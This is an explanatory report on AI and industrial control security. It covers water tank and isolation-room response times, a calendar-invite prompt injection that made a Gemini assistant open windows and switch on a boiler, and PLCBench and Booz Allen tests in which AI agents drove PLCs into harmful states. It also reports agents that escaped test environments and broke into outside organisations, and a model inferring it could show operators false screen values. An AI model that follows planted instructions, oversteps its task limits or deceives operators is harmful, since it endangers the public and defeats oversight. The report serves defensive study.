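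time until overflow = free space ÷ net inflow

Suppose an AI at a waterworks leaves an inlet valve open. The tank has 300 cubic metres of free space, and water enters 200 cubic metres an hour faster than it leaves, so the tank overflows after 90 minutes.

Staff need part of those 90 minutes to notice the problem and reach the site. If the technician on call needs 45 minutes to drive there and five to close the valve by hand, someone has to notice within 40 minutes. Whether they do can depend on where the alarm is set. A float switch that trips when 100 cubic metres of free space remain gives 30 minutes' warning, which is too little for the drive. One that trips at 200 cubic metres gives an hour. The switch also needs its own wiring to the alarm, because the operator's screen may look normal if an AI has misread the level or an intruder has falsified it.

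Staff have much less time to respond when the problem is in an isolation room. A room for an infectious patient keeps germs in by staying at a slightly lower pressure than the corridor, so that air leaks inward. (A room that protects a patient with a weak immune system is kept at a higher pressure instead.) The difference lasts only while the fans remove more air than they supply. If an AI slows the extract fan, air seeping in around the door can cancel the difference within minutes, or sooner if the room is leaky. A nurse who sees the warning light can shut the door and call an engineer, but the pressure difference will probably be gone before the engineer arrives.

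A cold store falls somewhere in between. A full freezer with its doors shut may stay cold for hours, which gave staff at the Israeli plant time to notice the temperature rising. The compressors failed much faster than the food warmed, and by then they were beyond saving.

A human supervisor who watches and corrects is a reasonable safeguard for a large tank but a poor one for an isolation room, where the protection has to be automatic and local, such as a pressure switch that restores the fan speed. If a person must instead approve a command before it takes effect, she can take as long as she needs, however fast the process is. CISA and its partners accordingly advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. But a control loop may issue a new command every second, and nobody can approve those one by one, so approval suits occasional changes, such as a new setpoint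 for the week.

### The smart-home experiment

The closest thing to a public test of tricking an AI agent into moving physical equipment took place in an apartment. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (*Invitation Is All You Need!*, 2025) studied assistants based on Gemini, Google's language model, which can read a user's email and calendar and operate lights, boilers and windows through Google Home. Using only their own accounts and devices, the researchers sent the user an ordinary calendar invitation with instructions planted in its title, then had the user ask the assistant about upcoming events.

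The assistant then opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights, none of which the user had requested. The attacker needed only the user's email address and calendar settings that allowed the invitation.

Google had separated the assistant's components so that the one that read the calendar could not launch the one that ran the home. But the calendar component passed its output, including the planted text, to a central model that could launch either. Separating the tools would likewise do little to protect a hospital if a single model reads contractors' work orders through one and changes ventilation setpoints through another.

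Nassi and colleagues describe 14 scenarios, most of them about problems such as data theft and spam, and score each by its likelihood and its worst effect. They rated opening the windows a critical risk and switching on the boiler a high one. The windows were rated critical because someone could photograph the user at home through them. The researchers rated the risk of a burglar climbing in one step lower. They report that 73 percent of the threats were high or critical, but the list in the paper shows ten out of 14, or 71 percent. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, not measurements of how often such attacks happen or succeed. The researchers did not demonstrate a few of the scenarios, including a worm that would spread by email, but inferred them from the attacks they did demonstrate.

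The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and the company asked for 90 days to fix the problem. In a statement that June, Google listed more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. It said it had rolled these out to users before the research became public. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had used them to open a window. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a full set of defences, which overlaps with Google's but isn't identical, would make the attacks unlikely rather than very likely and lower the risk from the window attack from critical to medium. They reasoned that an attacker would then need months of work and expensive computers. They did not test this estimate by repeating the attacks against a fully defended assistant.

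The experiment used models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would follow planted text. It is much stronger evidence that text planted in a document can make an agent operate a motor when the agent has access to both. A professional building system may reject extreme values, and its agent may have no inbox that strangers can write to. Those protections depend on how engineers set up each hospital's system.

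### Physical attacks so far

In November 2023 a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, displayed the message "You have been hacked." The controller was connected to the internet with its factory password, according to Nathan Hammer, a Substack writer who draws on the official reports. Operators took it offline and ran the station by hand. In an advisory, the US government counted at least 75 compromised controllers of that make, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems, and blamed a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In January 2024 attackers guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hammer's summary of the US Treasury's account. At the rate of the imaginary tank above, that would have spilled 100 to 150 cubic metres.

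A much wider attack hit Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026. State officials said it had targeted more than 30 water systems, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). Minnesota's IT agency told The Hacker News that it was still working out how many of them had been disrupted (*Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline*, 2026). The water plant in Braham went offline, and the city asked residents to use less water until treatment resumed. Plymouth lost communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations and ran them manually. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reported that no city had asked residents to change how they used drinking water, which conflicts with Braham's request unless the city had already withdrawn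 it.

Officials had not named an attacker at the time of these reports. Four days before the attack, US agencies had updated a warning about Iranian-affiliated intruders who altered what operators saw on their screens and disabled alarm and shutdown logic at other sites. Such tampering would remove most of the 90 minutes in the tank example, because nobody would know the tank was filling. Attacks on water utilities in other states followed. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*, citing the Telegraph, reports 12 affected states, with flooding, low pressure and advice to boil water in some places.

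The same month, an attack stopped a small British power plant. The UK government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The four-day shutdown and the link to Iran are less well supported, since they come from reports in the Telegraph and the Financial Times, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*. Some accounts call it a gas-turbine plant, which the government has not confirmed.

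On the morning of 29 December 2025, attackers stopped a steam turbine and the treatment of process water at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The operators' quick response limited the effect, according to CERT Polska's official report, *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. In Køge, Denmark, intruders tampered with a municipal water supplier's controls and burst a pipe, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q4 2025* (2026). Cooling Post reported in November 2026 that a second cyberattack had hit refrigerators and freezers in supermarkets across Europe.

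The usual source for an overall count of attacks with physical consequences is the yearly report by Ginter and colleagues, which the security company Waterfall publishes with an incident database called ICS STRIVE. They found 57 such attacks in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. In *Number of Cyber Incidents With a Physical Impact Down in 2025*, Dale Peterson (2026), an industrial security analyst who praises their method, considers the number very small and largely unchanged since 2022. Ginter and colleagues expect the number to rise again in 2026 and 2027. Waterfall has an interest in that forecast because it sells hardware that protects control networks, though it published the decline at the top of the report.

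Besides hacked control systems, the 57 incidents include ransomware that locked only office computers but still stopped production, and the grounding of the MSC Antonia. State-backed attackers and activists, who usually intend physical effects, account for 14 of the incidents, twice as many as the year before. In one of the less dramatic incidents, someone operated a Norwegian dam incorrectly for several hours. The count excludes hospitals.

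AI installed in the controls doesn't appear as a cause in any of these incidents. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* notes that nobody has publicly attributed the recent attacks on American water utilities or the British plant to AI, even as a tool the attackers used. The known causes are mostly factory passwords, guessed passwords and equipment left open to the internet. A utility would do more to prevent the next flood by fixing these weaknesses than by arguing about AI.

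The clean record is less reassuring than it looks because Ginter and colleagues count only deliberate attacks and exclude errors and software failures. If a tank overflowed because a model had drifted, it would not be among the 57 even if the utility announced it. The utility also might not announce it, or might not know that the model caused the overflow.

### Running the plant by hand

Plymouth and the station near Aliquippa kept the water flowing because their staff could run the equipment manually. After the attack in Minnesota, Chris Butera, who leads cybersecurity at CISA, urged operators to plan and practise working under degraded conditions, by hand or through a second control path. Being able to work this way also protects a plant when its AI fails or its owner has to switch the AI off.

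Some plants have lost the ability to operate manually. When attackers twice disabled the Russian system that issues certificates for animal products in 2025, some meat-packing plants switched to printed certificates. Others had automated so thoroughly that they had no manual process to return to. Although no machine in those plants had failed, Ginter and colleagues report that many plants stopped work for days.

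A plant with working controls may still have to stop if its operators can't see what it is doing. In February 2020, ransomware locked the operators' screens at an American gas pipeline company. Hammer, citing CISA, writes that the company shut the pipeline for about two days, even though the attack never touched the controllers and the company never lost control of the line. If an AI went down at a plant whose staff rely on it to interpret thousands of readings, the plant could be in a similar position, because the staff would still see the data but no one would be confident about what it meant.

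Ordinary automation has been eroding manual skills for decades, and staffing has shrunk with it. Hammer observes that remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six. To run that plant by hand, the owner would have to find four more people who know it for every shift. AI could make this worse because it takes over judgement as well as labour. An operator who has spent five years accepting a model's recommended chlorine dose may no longer know how much to add when the river is muddy, even if they still know how to work the dosing valve. CISA and its partners warn of this loss of skill, and want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

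The fallback also has to last as long as the repairs. The engineers at the Israeli food plant needed days to rebuild a single controller, so a crew that can run its plant by hand for only one night may have to shut it down before the controls are working again. An owner can test this by switching the AI off on an ordinary working day, with the vendor on the phone, and leaving it off for longer than one shift.

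## Can AI agents attack control systems from outside?

Keeping AI agents out of a plant doesn't stop an attacker from using one against it. Tests of such attacks give some idea of what an owner risks by leaving a controller where outsiders can reach it. They are also relevant to agents the owner might install, because an agent hijacked through prompt injection, or one that has badly misunderstood its task, could do much of what an attacker's agent can do and would start with a working login.

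Attackers who want to break machinery have often lacked the engineering knowledge to do it. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), but knowing which valve position will destroy a compressor requires understanding refrigeration. The article cites ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants. Its author wrote a working routine for spreading it by USB stick but never finished the part that would operate the equipment. If AI agents can work out the engineering for themselves, attackers' lack of knowledge will protect plants less.

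### The PLCBench experiment

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can attack control systems from outside. The researchers, from universities in China and Britain, used four real commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs), made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, but simulated the process they controlled. A computer calculated how tanks and heaters would respond to each command and sent the resulting sensor readings back to the PLC.

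The simplest of the four processes was a single tank with a level control. The others were a heater, a heated tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and a group of four connected tanks. For each process the researchers defined a harmful condition, such as a tank more than 85 percent full or a temperature above 130 °C. A run succeeded only if the condition lasted 30 consecutive seconds.

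Every agent began with network access to its PLC, so the experiment skipped the break-in. The agent received the PLC's address, a description of the process, the harmful goal and some live readings. It had to find out for itself how to communicate with the PLC and which stored values affected the pumps or heaters, and it had one hour and 100 actions in which to do so. Each model tried every pairing of PLC and process three times:

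5 models × 4 PLCs × 4 processes × 3 attempts = 240 runs

Separate software recorded the network traffic and the state of the process and scored each run by fixed rules, so an agent could not earn credit just by claiming success. The researchers checked in advance that each process stayed safe for an hour without interference, and that a script with full knowledge of the system could cause the harmful condition.

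The agents sustained the harmful condition in 75 of 240 runs, or 31.3 percent. In 98 runs they never obtained a valid reading from the PLC. In 62 they changed a value that mattered to the process but failed to hold the harmful condition for the full 30 seconds. The other five runs ended after a valid reading but before any relevant change.

| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | Pairings with at least one success (of 16) | Pairings with three successes in three attempts |
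|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Success rates differed widely between models. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 79 percent of its runs, and its successful runs took a median of 38 actions. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 runs, or about 19 percent. Refusals counted as failures, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model lacked the skill.

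Whether an agent got a first reading depended heavily on the PLC. Agents got one in all 60 runs on the Siemens controller and 58 of 60 on the Schneider, but in 12 of 60 on each of the other two. Because each communication protocol appeared on only one controller, the experiment can't show whether the protocol or something else about the equipment made the difference. In a further test, the researchers replaced the PLCs with software versions that all used one common protocol, and the agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar equipment delays an agent but shouldn't count as a security measure.

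In 141 of the 142 runs where an agent got a valid reading from a PLC, the agent then changed a value on it. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable, so this rate isn't an estimate for real plants. But an owner who promises an AI "read-only" access to a writable PLC has to enforce that limit outside the PLC.

After that, the difficulty was the process itself. Agents that had changed a relevant value succeeded in 25 of 34 runs with the single tank but in only 11 of 33 with the four connected tanks, where they had to fill one tank while keeping another about half full. The controllers' protective logic guarded only against extremes. For example, the heater's cut-out acted above 135 °C, although the harmful range began at 130 °C. Zhou and colleagues advise owners to guard the whole hazardous range and, where the consequences justify it, to install safety mechanisms that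 don't depend on values the same connection can change.

### What the results mean for an agent inside the plant

One comparison in PLCBench applies directly to AI that an owner installs. PLCBench repeated 90 runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers and gave the agents more data about the process, including intermediate measurements and the state of the control loop. Among runs that reached a relevant write, the success rate rose from 44.2 percent (38 of 86) to 64.0 percent (57 of 89). The agents got better at steering the process, but not at finding or reading the PLC, which they had already managed every time.

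A plant's own AI agent would usually have this kind of data, since owners install such agents to analyse it. It would also have a working connection, and the lack of one stopped 98 of the 240 runs. An attacker who hijacked an installed agent with write access could therefore start past the point where many of the agents in the experiment failed.

The 64 percent figure isn't the chance of damage, because PLCBench gave its agents a harmful goal, whereas a planted instruction has to get past the model's training and any filters around it. An installed agent may also have tools that can change only a few values within fixed limits. Zhou and colleagues advise keeping access to detailed monitoring data separate from permission to write. An AI that predicts pump failures from thousands of readings, for example, doesn't need permission to start the pump.

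The experiment had no operators who might have noticed a tank's rising level, and no equipment that could break. Agents created a lesser warning condition for five seconds in 115 runs, but in 40 of those they did not go on to reach the full harmful condition. Operators in a real control room might have used that time to respond, although the researchers didn't test how long a response would take.

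In other respects the results may understate the danger. Of the 48 runs in which agents found the Beckhoff controller but couldn't read from it, 40 used all 100 actions, so a longer attempt might have gone further. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives some reason to think so. It compared seven models on a simulated corporate network and a simulated industrial control system. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, performance rose by a roughly constant amount, and they saw no sign of a plateau.

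### From the network's edge to a robotic arm

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large American government contractor, tested a longer attack that included breaking in. It built an isolated network in Chantilly, Virginia, to resemble a factory's. Help Net Security reports that the network had hundreds of IT and OT devices in layered zones, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the company used two advanced models, which it declined to name, and published its findings on 6 October 2026.

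The models met all eight objectives that Booz Allen set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes. The operators gave the models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no engineering documents or source code.

The models had to wait for a person's approval before exploiting any weakness or doing anything with a physical effect. This made the test safer but less like an autonomous attack, because an expert could in principle have stopped a clumsy step that would have exposed a real intruder. The 16 minutes therefore measure how fast a supervised model can work in a network where nobody is trying to remove it.

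Some safeguards worked, at least for a while. Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged their activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often tried another method or found another way in. They mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so their benefit to an attacker was saving time and specialist labour.

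A single exposed connection can give an attacker access to many devices. In the laboratory, a SCADA gateway, a server that links the operators' software to the equipment, already had logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every PLC that the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could reach all of them without logging in again. The model also inferred that it could send commands to the controllers while showing false values on the operators' screens. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model did not actually deceive a real operator. A plant that installs an AI assistant on such a gateway, even just to write shift reports, may give it access to every connected device unless someone restricts its account.

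Booz Allen has several reasons to publicise results like these. Its web page *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* promotes an OT security laboratory in Chantilly. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that the company launched a product for misleading attackers' AI together with another report on AI attacks. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* describes the company's partnership with OpenAI. None of this makes the result false, and the company calls its findings preliminary. But it chose both the objectives and the network, and "eight out of eight" is weaker evidence than PLCBench's 31.3 percent because it doesn't show how often the models would fail if they tried again.

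The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no security product to sell, has separately tested whether AI models can break into a company's network. Its hardest exercise, Zero Energy, simulates the office and research network of a fictional company, with no attack route planted in it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target part of the network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

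The exercise involved no industrial equipment, but attackers often reach OT through the office network, so it makes the first part of Booz Allen's result more believable. It also suggests that PLCBench's results will soon be out of date, since the best model in that experiment was GPT 5.5.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, however, and no security team was watching the network. The designers had also intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a mistake in a router's configuration let them skip that step. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, though he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

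Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists Haigh's advice, which includes dealing with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". That is hard even for an office network. A waterworks that has to plan an outage weeks ahead to update a controller can't do it, so it has to rely on keeping intruders away from the controller.

Defenders can also use AI to work faster. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used an AI system called ALOHA to reconstruct a simulated attack of more than 100 steps on a water treatment plant and prepare defences. PNNL (2026) says this took three hours instead of the usual weeks. The laboratory developed the system itself and wants people to test it in other settings.

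### Planning an attack and writing the code for one

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, studied only how AI models plan attacks. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests on ten models. Most of these (13,884) tested a single decision, while 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan and 576 were simulated runs. The targets were fictional water and power systems. Frenos told each model what the target looked like, what access the model already had, which actions were possible and what it should achieve. According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, the researchers then checked whether the plan would have worked in the simulation.

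The three best models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts. Three other frontier models, which are among the most advanced available, did so in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best foreign open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, reached 36.2 percent, and the best American one reached 5.2 percent. Frenos has not named any of the models, so outsiders can't check the figures or tell whether the lower-scoring models lacked ability or refused to help.

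Carrying out an attack takes much more than a good plan. The models sometimes left out a critical step or assumed access they didn't have, and Frenos stressed that it had not shown AI can find a target or carry out an attack without human direction. It had also given the models information that an outsider would first have to collect. A maintenance agent with a plant's equipment lists and network diagrams could already have much of that information. Frenos benefits commercially if operators worry about AI attacks, though it published these limits along with the 90 percent figure.

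Forescout, another security company, found the work much harder. Its researchers used AI to adapt a known attack on one PLC to work on another. They first crashed the second PLC and eventually ran their own code on it. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that this took a lot of expert help and that the final stage alone cost more than $500 in AI services. A later attempt to take the attack further left the PLC permanently unusable.

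Forescout concluded that, for now, most attackers would find easier methods. That conclusion is fairly credible because a security company has little to gain from playing down a threat. TechRadar adds that a cost of 500 dollars would not deter a state.

The difficulty of this kind of attack protects an owner only if the PLC rejects ordinary commands from unauthorized users. The agents in PLCBench didn't need a software flaw, because they used functions that were available to anyone who could reach the controllers over the network. Network access therefore matters much more than the effort of writing an exploit.

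### AI in real attacks

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in health care and the emergency services. The criminal did not use ransomware, but threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic had little reason to invent misuse of its own product, although the report also advertised the company's monitoring.

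Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the municipal water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The attacker used AI to look for a way into the utility's controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack* reports that the security company Dragos examined 350 files and other traces from the campaign, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run tools, and OpenAI's GPT models mainly to analyse the stolen data.

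Inside the utility's office network, Claude identified a SCADA and industrial gateway platform as a valuable target. According to Dragos, the attacker had not previously set out to attack operational technology (OT). Claude then helped look for a path from the office network to the water controls and produced lists of default and known passwords to try. The attempt failed. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* says Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the operational systems.

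Dragos also found no new technique for attacking control systems. AI had helped the attacker use public methods faster and had pointed out equipment that an office hacker might have overlooked. Dragos also sells security, but its evidence came from a real intrusion, and an attack that failed at the control system is less useful for selling security than one that succeeded. The case is consistent with the laboratory tests, which suggest that an AI can quickly find the connection between the office and the plant, and that the outcome then depends on how well the owner has protected it. In Aliquippa, where the controller still had its factory password, intruders got in without any known help from AI.

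On 19 August 2026, CISA, the FBI and other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) says that the attackers searched for controllers exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. They also built tools that resembled legitimate monitoring software and could read from and write to the controllers.

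The agencies believe the attackers were mostly studying their targets so that they could disrupt them later. The advisory describes people using AI to write code, not an agent choosing its own next step. According to the article, the activity is probably linked to that summer's attacks on American water systems, which nobody has publicly attributed to AI.

PLCBench used an older controller from the same Siemens family, and GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 12 of its runs against it. The experiment used its own control programs and settings, so the results don't show what would happen at a particular waterworks. They do suggest that once an attacker can reach the controller, its owner shouldn't count on the attacker not understanding the process. The agencies advised taking PLCs off the internet, separating OT from IT, allowing only authorised engineering workstations to connect, and requiring a second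 form of login for all remote access. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, also thought the warning had more to do with basic access than with AI.

### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 some agents attacked outside organisations although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude had broken into other organisations in a handful of 141,006 security tests. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Claude mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

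These agents had been given offensive tasks, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often an agent that schedules maintenance would attack anything. But the incidents show that an agent can do serious damage without a malicious user if it misunderstands the limits of its task. Leo Simonovich, who leads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat the incidents as near-misses. His company supplies such operators, but the comparison seems fair because a building agent that mistook the live ventilation system for a test copy could also do damage without an attacker.

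Anthropic meant to cut its tests off from the internet and relied on a network setting to do this, without physically disconnecting them. An error left a connection open. The breaches began as early as April, and no one noticed them until July.

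## Would an air gap keep the risk out?

An air gap has no setting that someone could get wrong, unlike the network restriction in Anthropic's tests. A command can reach a pump's controller only as a signal through a cable or by radio. If neither connects the controller to an outside network, nobody outside can send it a command, however capable their AI model is.

Other defences lack this property. A filter that catches this year's prompt injections may miss next year's, and a model trained to refuse harmful tasks may still carry one out in a situation its developers didn't foresee. Eric Vaughan, who runs the software companies GFI Software, IgniteTech and Khoros, bases his case for disconnection on this difference. *Firma řízená agenty*, an article by Dolejš in the Czech magazine Computertrends, reports that Vaughan regards making models trustworthy as a research problem with no date for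 a solution, and limiting what they can reach as an engineering problem with known solutions.

Vaughan also argues that firewalls used to be more effective because skilled attackers were scarce and needed weeks to find one badly configured machine. If AI can do the same search in minutes, a network with one such mistake is now less safe, even if its owner has changed nothing. Booz Allen's 16-minute run is consistent with this argument, though nobody was defending that network.

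The argument for an air gap is sound if there is no path into the control system, and the owner has to keep it that way every day for the life of the plant.

### Four ways to separate a control network

People sometimes call a network "air-gapped" even when a cable still connects it to the outside. The four arrangements below differ in what can get through.

| Arrangement | What blocks a command from outside | What can still get in | What typically defeats it |
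|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No network link exists | Whatever people carry in, such as USB drives, laptops and new equipment | An infected drive, or a modem that someone adds |
| Data diode | Hardware passes data outwards only | Whatever people carry in | A forgotten second cable that bypasses the diode |
| Segmented network with a buffer zone | Firewalls allow only listed traffic | Listed traffic, including commands from anyone with a stolen login | A stolen password, a loose rule or a flaw in the firewall |
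| Cloud service behind a software rule | A setting, on machines that still have a physical connection | Anything, once the rule fails | One wrong setting, or one service that the rule doesn't cover |

A data diode typically sends data as light through a fibre, with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. The receiver cannot send light back, so no software error can reverse the flow. Many network protocols require the receiver to confirm what it gets, so vendors add software on each side that handles the confirmations locally. Kris Voorspoels of OPSWAT, a company that sells diodes, recommends them for feeding data to AI systems because the return path stays closed even if someone misconfigures or hacks the software. He is right about the diode, but it protects only the cable it sits in.

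Segmentation is more convenient because engineers and suppliers can still log in through the buffer zone. It also gives some protection to old equipment that nobody can patch. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) recommends it for that purpose, along with close monitoring and firewalls that can block intrusions. Lee works for Cisco, which sells such firewalls.

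But every permitted connection is a possible way in, and a cloud AI service needs at least one. In IT Brew's *Network segmentation, MCP, and how to make AI trustworthy* (2026), Robert Barton, also of Cisco, described a "tug-of-war" between strict segmentation and cloud-based AI models. An intruder may also control the office side of the firewall already. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA's testers gained full control of the office domain at two American infrastructure organisations, although defenders at one of them stopped the first intrusion within minutes.

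In May 2025, attackers exploited flaws in an American utility's software for managing mobile devices, copied login data and used it to move through the internal network. Investigators couldn't tell whether the attackers had moved towards the control systems, because the neighbouring networks kept too few records, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026). With a verified air gap, the utility could at least have ruled out a route over the network.

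A software rule on a cloud service is the weakest of the four. Vaughan points out that OpenAI's escaped agents were contained only by an "internet off" setting on a shared cloud computer, and they got around it through one overlooked service. Security experts say in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) that standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking skills. A water company has the same kind of protection if it connects its controllers to a cloud AI and relies on a setting in the vendor's software to block commands.

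### What people carry across the gap

Isolated controllers still need repairs, updates and program changes, and people bring these in by hand. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, used this route to enter Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control network had no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives and in the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. When it found controllers that matched its target, it changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the change from the operators. Outside analysts estimate that the plant lost about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it.

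Stuxnet's developers could not rely on steering it once it was inside, so they planned the whole attack in advance, using detailed knowledge of the plant. An attacker with AI would face the same restriction. The most capable models need far more computing power than a controller or an engineer's laptop has, so an attacker can't bring one in on a USB drive and run it there. The attacker could bring in a script that an AI wrote beforehand, but it would have to work without the model's help, whereas the agents in PLCBench could see the result of each action before choosing the next. But smaller open-weight models already run on good laptops, so this protection may weaken.

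Vaughan accepts that isolation won't stop an intelligence service with someone inside the plant. He thinks it does keep a machine from stumbling into an attack, because an attack would then require a person, a plan and physical presence. That seems right for an AI agent that escapes from a test, but it is less true of ordinary malware, which can cross the gap on a technician's infected USB drive without anyone planning it.

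More plants now report such crossings. In a 2026 SANS survey on AI threats to control systems, 24 percent of respondents named compromised removable media as an entry point, up from 15 percent a year earlier. This category includes USB drives, engineers' laptops and media from suppliers. The share naming supply chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with a product or update before it arrives, rose from 21 to 30 percent. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that protection of removable media and portable devices fell from fourth to seventh among budget priorities over the same period.

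These figures are self-reported, and part of the rise may come from people looking harder or from a different mix of plants. They are also weaker evidence against air gaps than they seem, because 44 percent of respondents in the same survey named devices reachable from the internet, a route that a true air gap closes. An owner can reduce the risk from the remaining routes by scanning every drive on a separate computer, keeping a few laptops that never leave the site, and checking the digital signature on each update.

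Those checks matter more because an intruder who crosses the air gap may find easy targets. Robert Slaughter, who runs the software company Defense Unicorns, says in TechTarget's *Lines blur between enterprise SecOps and cyberdefense* that many defence systems run a lot of outdated software. Staff can also bring in hardware as well as malware. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *the air gap myth and reality* warns that someone with physical access can hide a device with a mobile SIM card in the equipment, which gives the isolated network a radio link.

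### Gaps that exist only on paper

Most unofficial links probably start innocently. For example, a chiller fails, the supplier is 500 kilometres away, and a technician plugs in a mobile modem so the supplier can look at the fault that afternoon. Nobody removes the modem afterwards. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each week that someone leaves such a link open.

Chance that the gap survives one year: 0.99^52 ≈ 0.59

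Suppose an air-gapped site has a 1 percent chance each week of gaining a connection that its network diagrams omit. If nobody removed these connections, about four in ten sites would have one after a year. If inspectors removed them all every four weeks, only about 2 percent of sites would have one at any given time. The weekly rate is invented, but the calculation shows why an owner has to keep checking an air gap after building it.

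An attacker can also persuade staff to open the link. After hours, supervisors often approve remote access by phone or radio because they recognise the caller's voice. AI can now imitate a voice from a short recording. One in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered deepfakes aimed at site staff.

The clearest evidence from inspections comes from American election offices. In July 2026 the government released a CISA report on tests of election systems, including many that officials had believed were out of reach. In multiple cases CISA's assessors "gained full network control within hours or days". Free Speech For People (2026), an advocacy group, says the report rejects the idea that voting systems are safe from remote attack because they aren't on the internet. Peter Navarro's *CISA warnings expose America’s election security gaps* quotes the same sentence, although Navarro,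 an adviser to President Trump, is on the opposite side from the group in the dispute over the 2020 election. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that CISA's September 2026 plan also warns that these systems are often accessible from general office networks.

The election office evidence doesn't cover control systems, and "multiple cases" doesn't give a failure rate. But owners of control systems make the same mistake. Vaughan says attackers reached water controllers in Minnesota through mobile modems with default passwords. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) describes a study by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory that identified 19.6 million distinct OT devices and services exposed to the internet in 2024. Building management products were among the most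 common.

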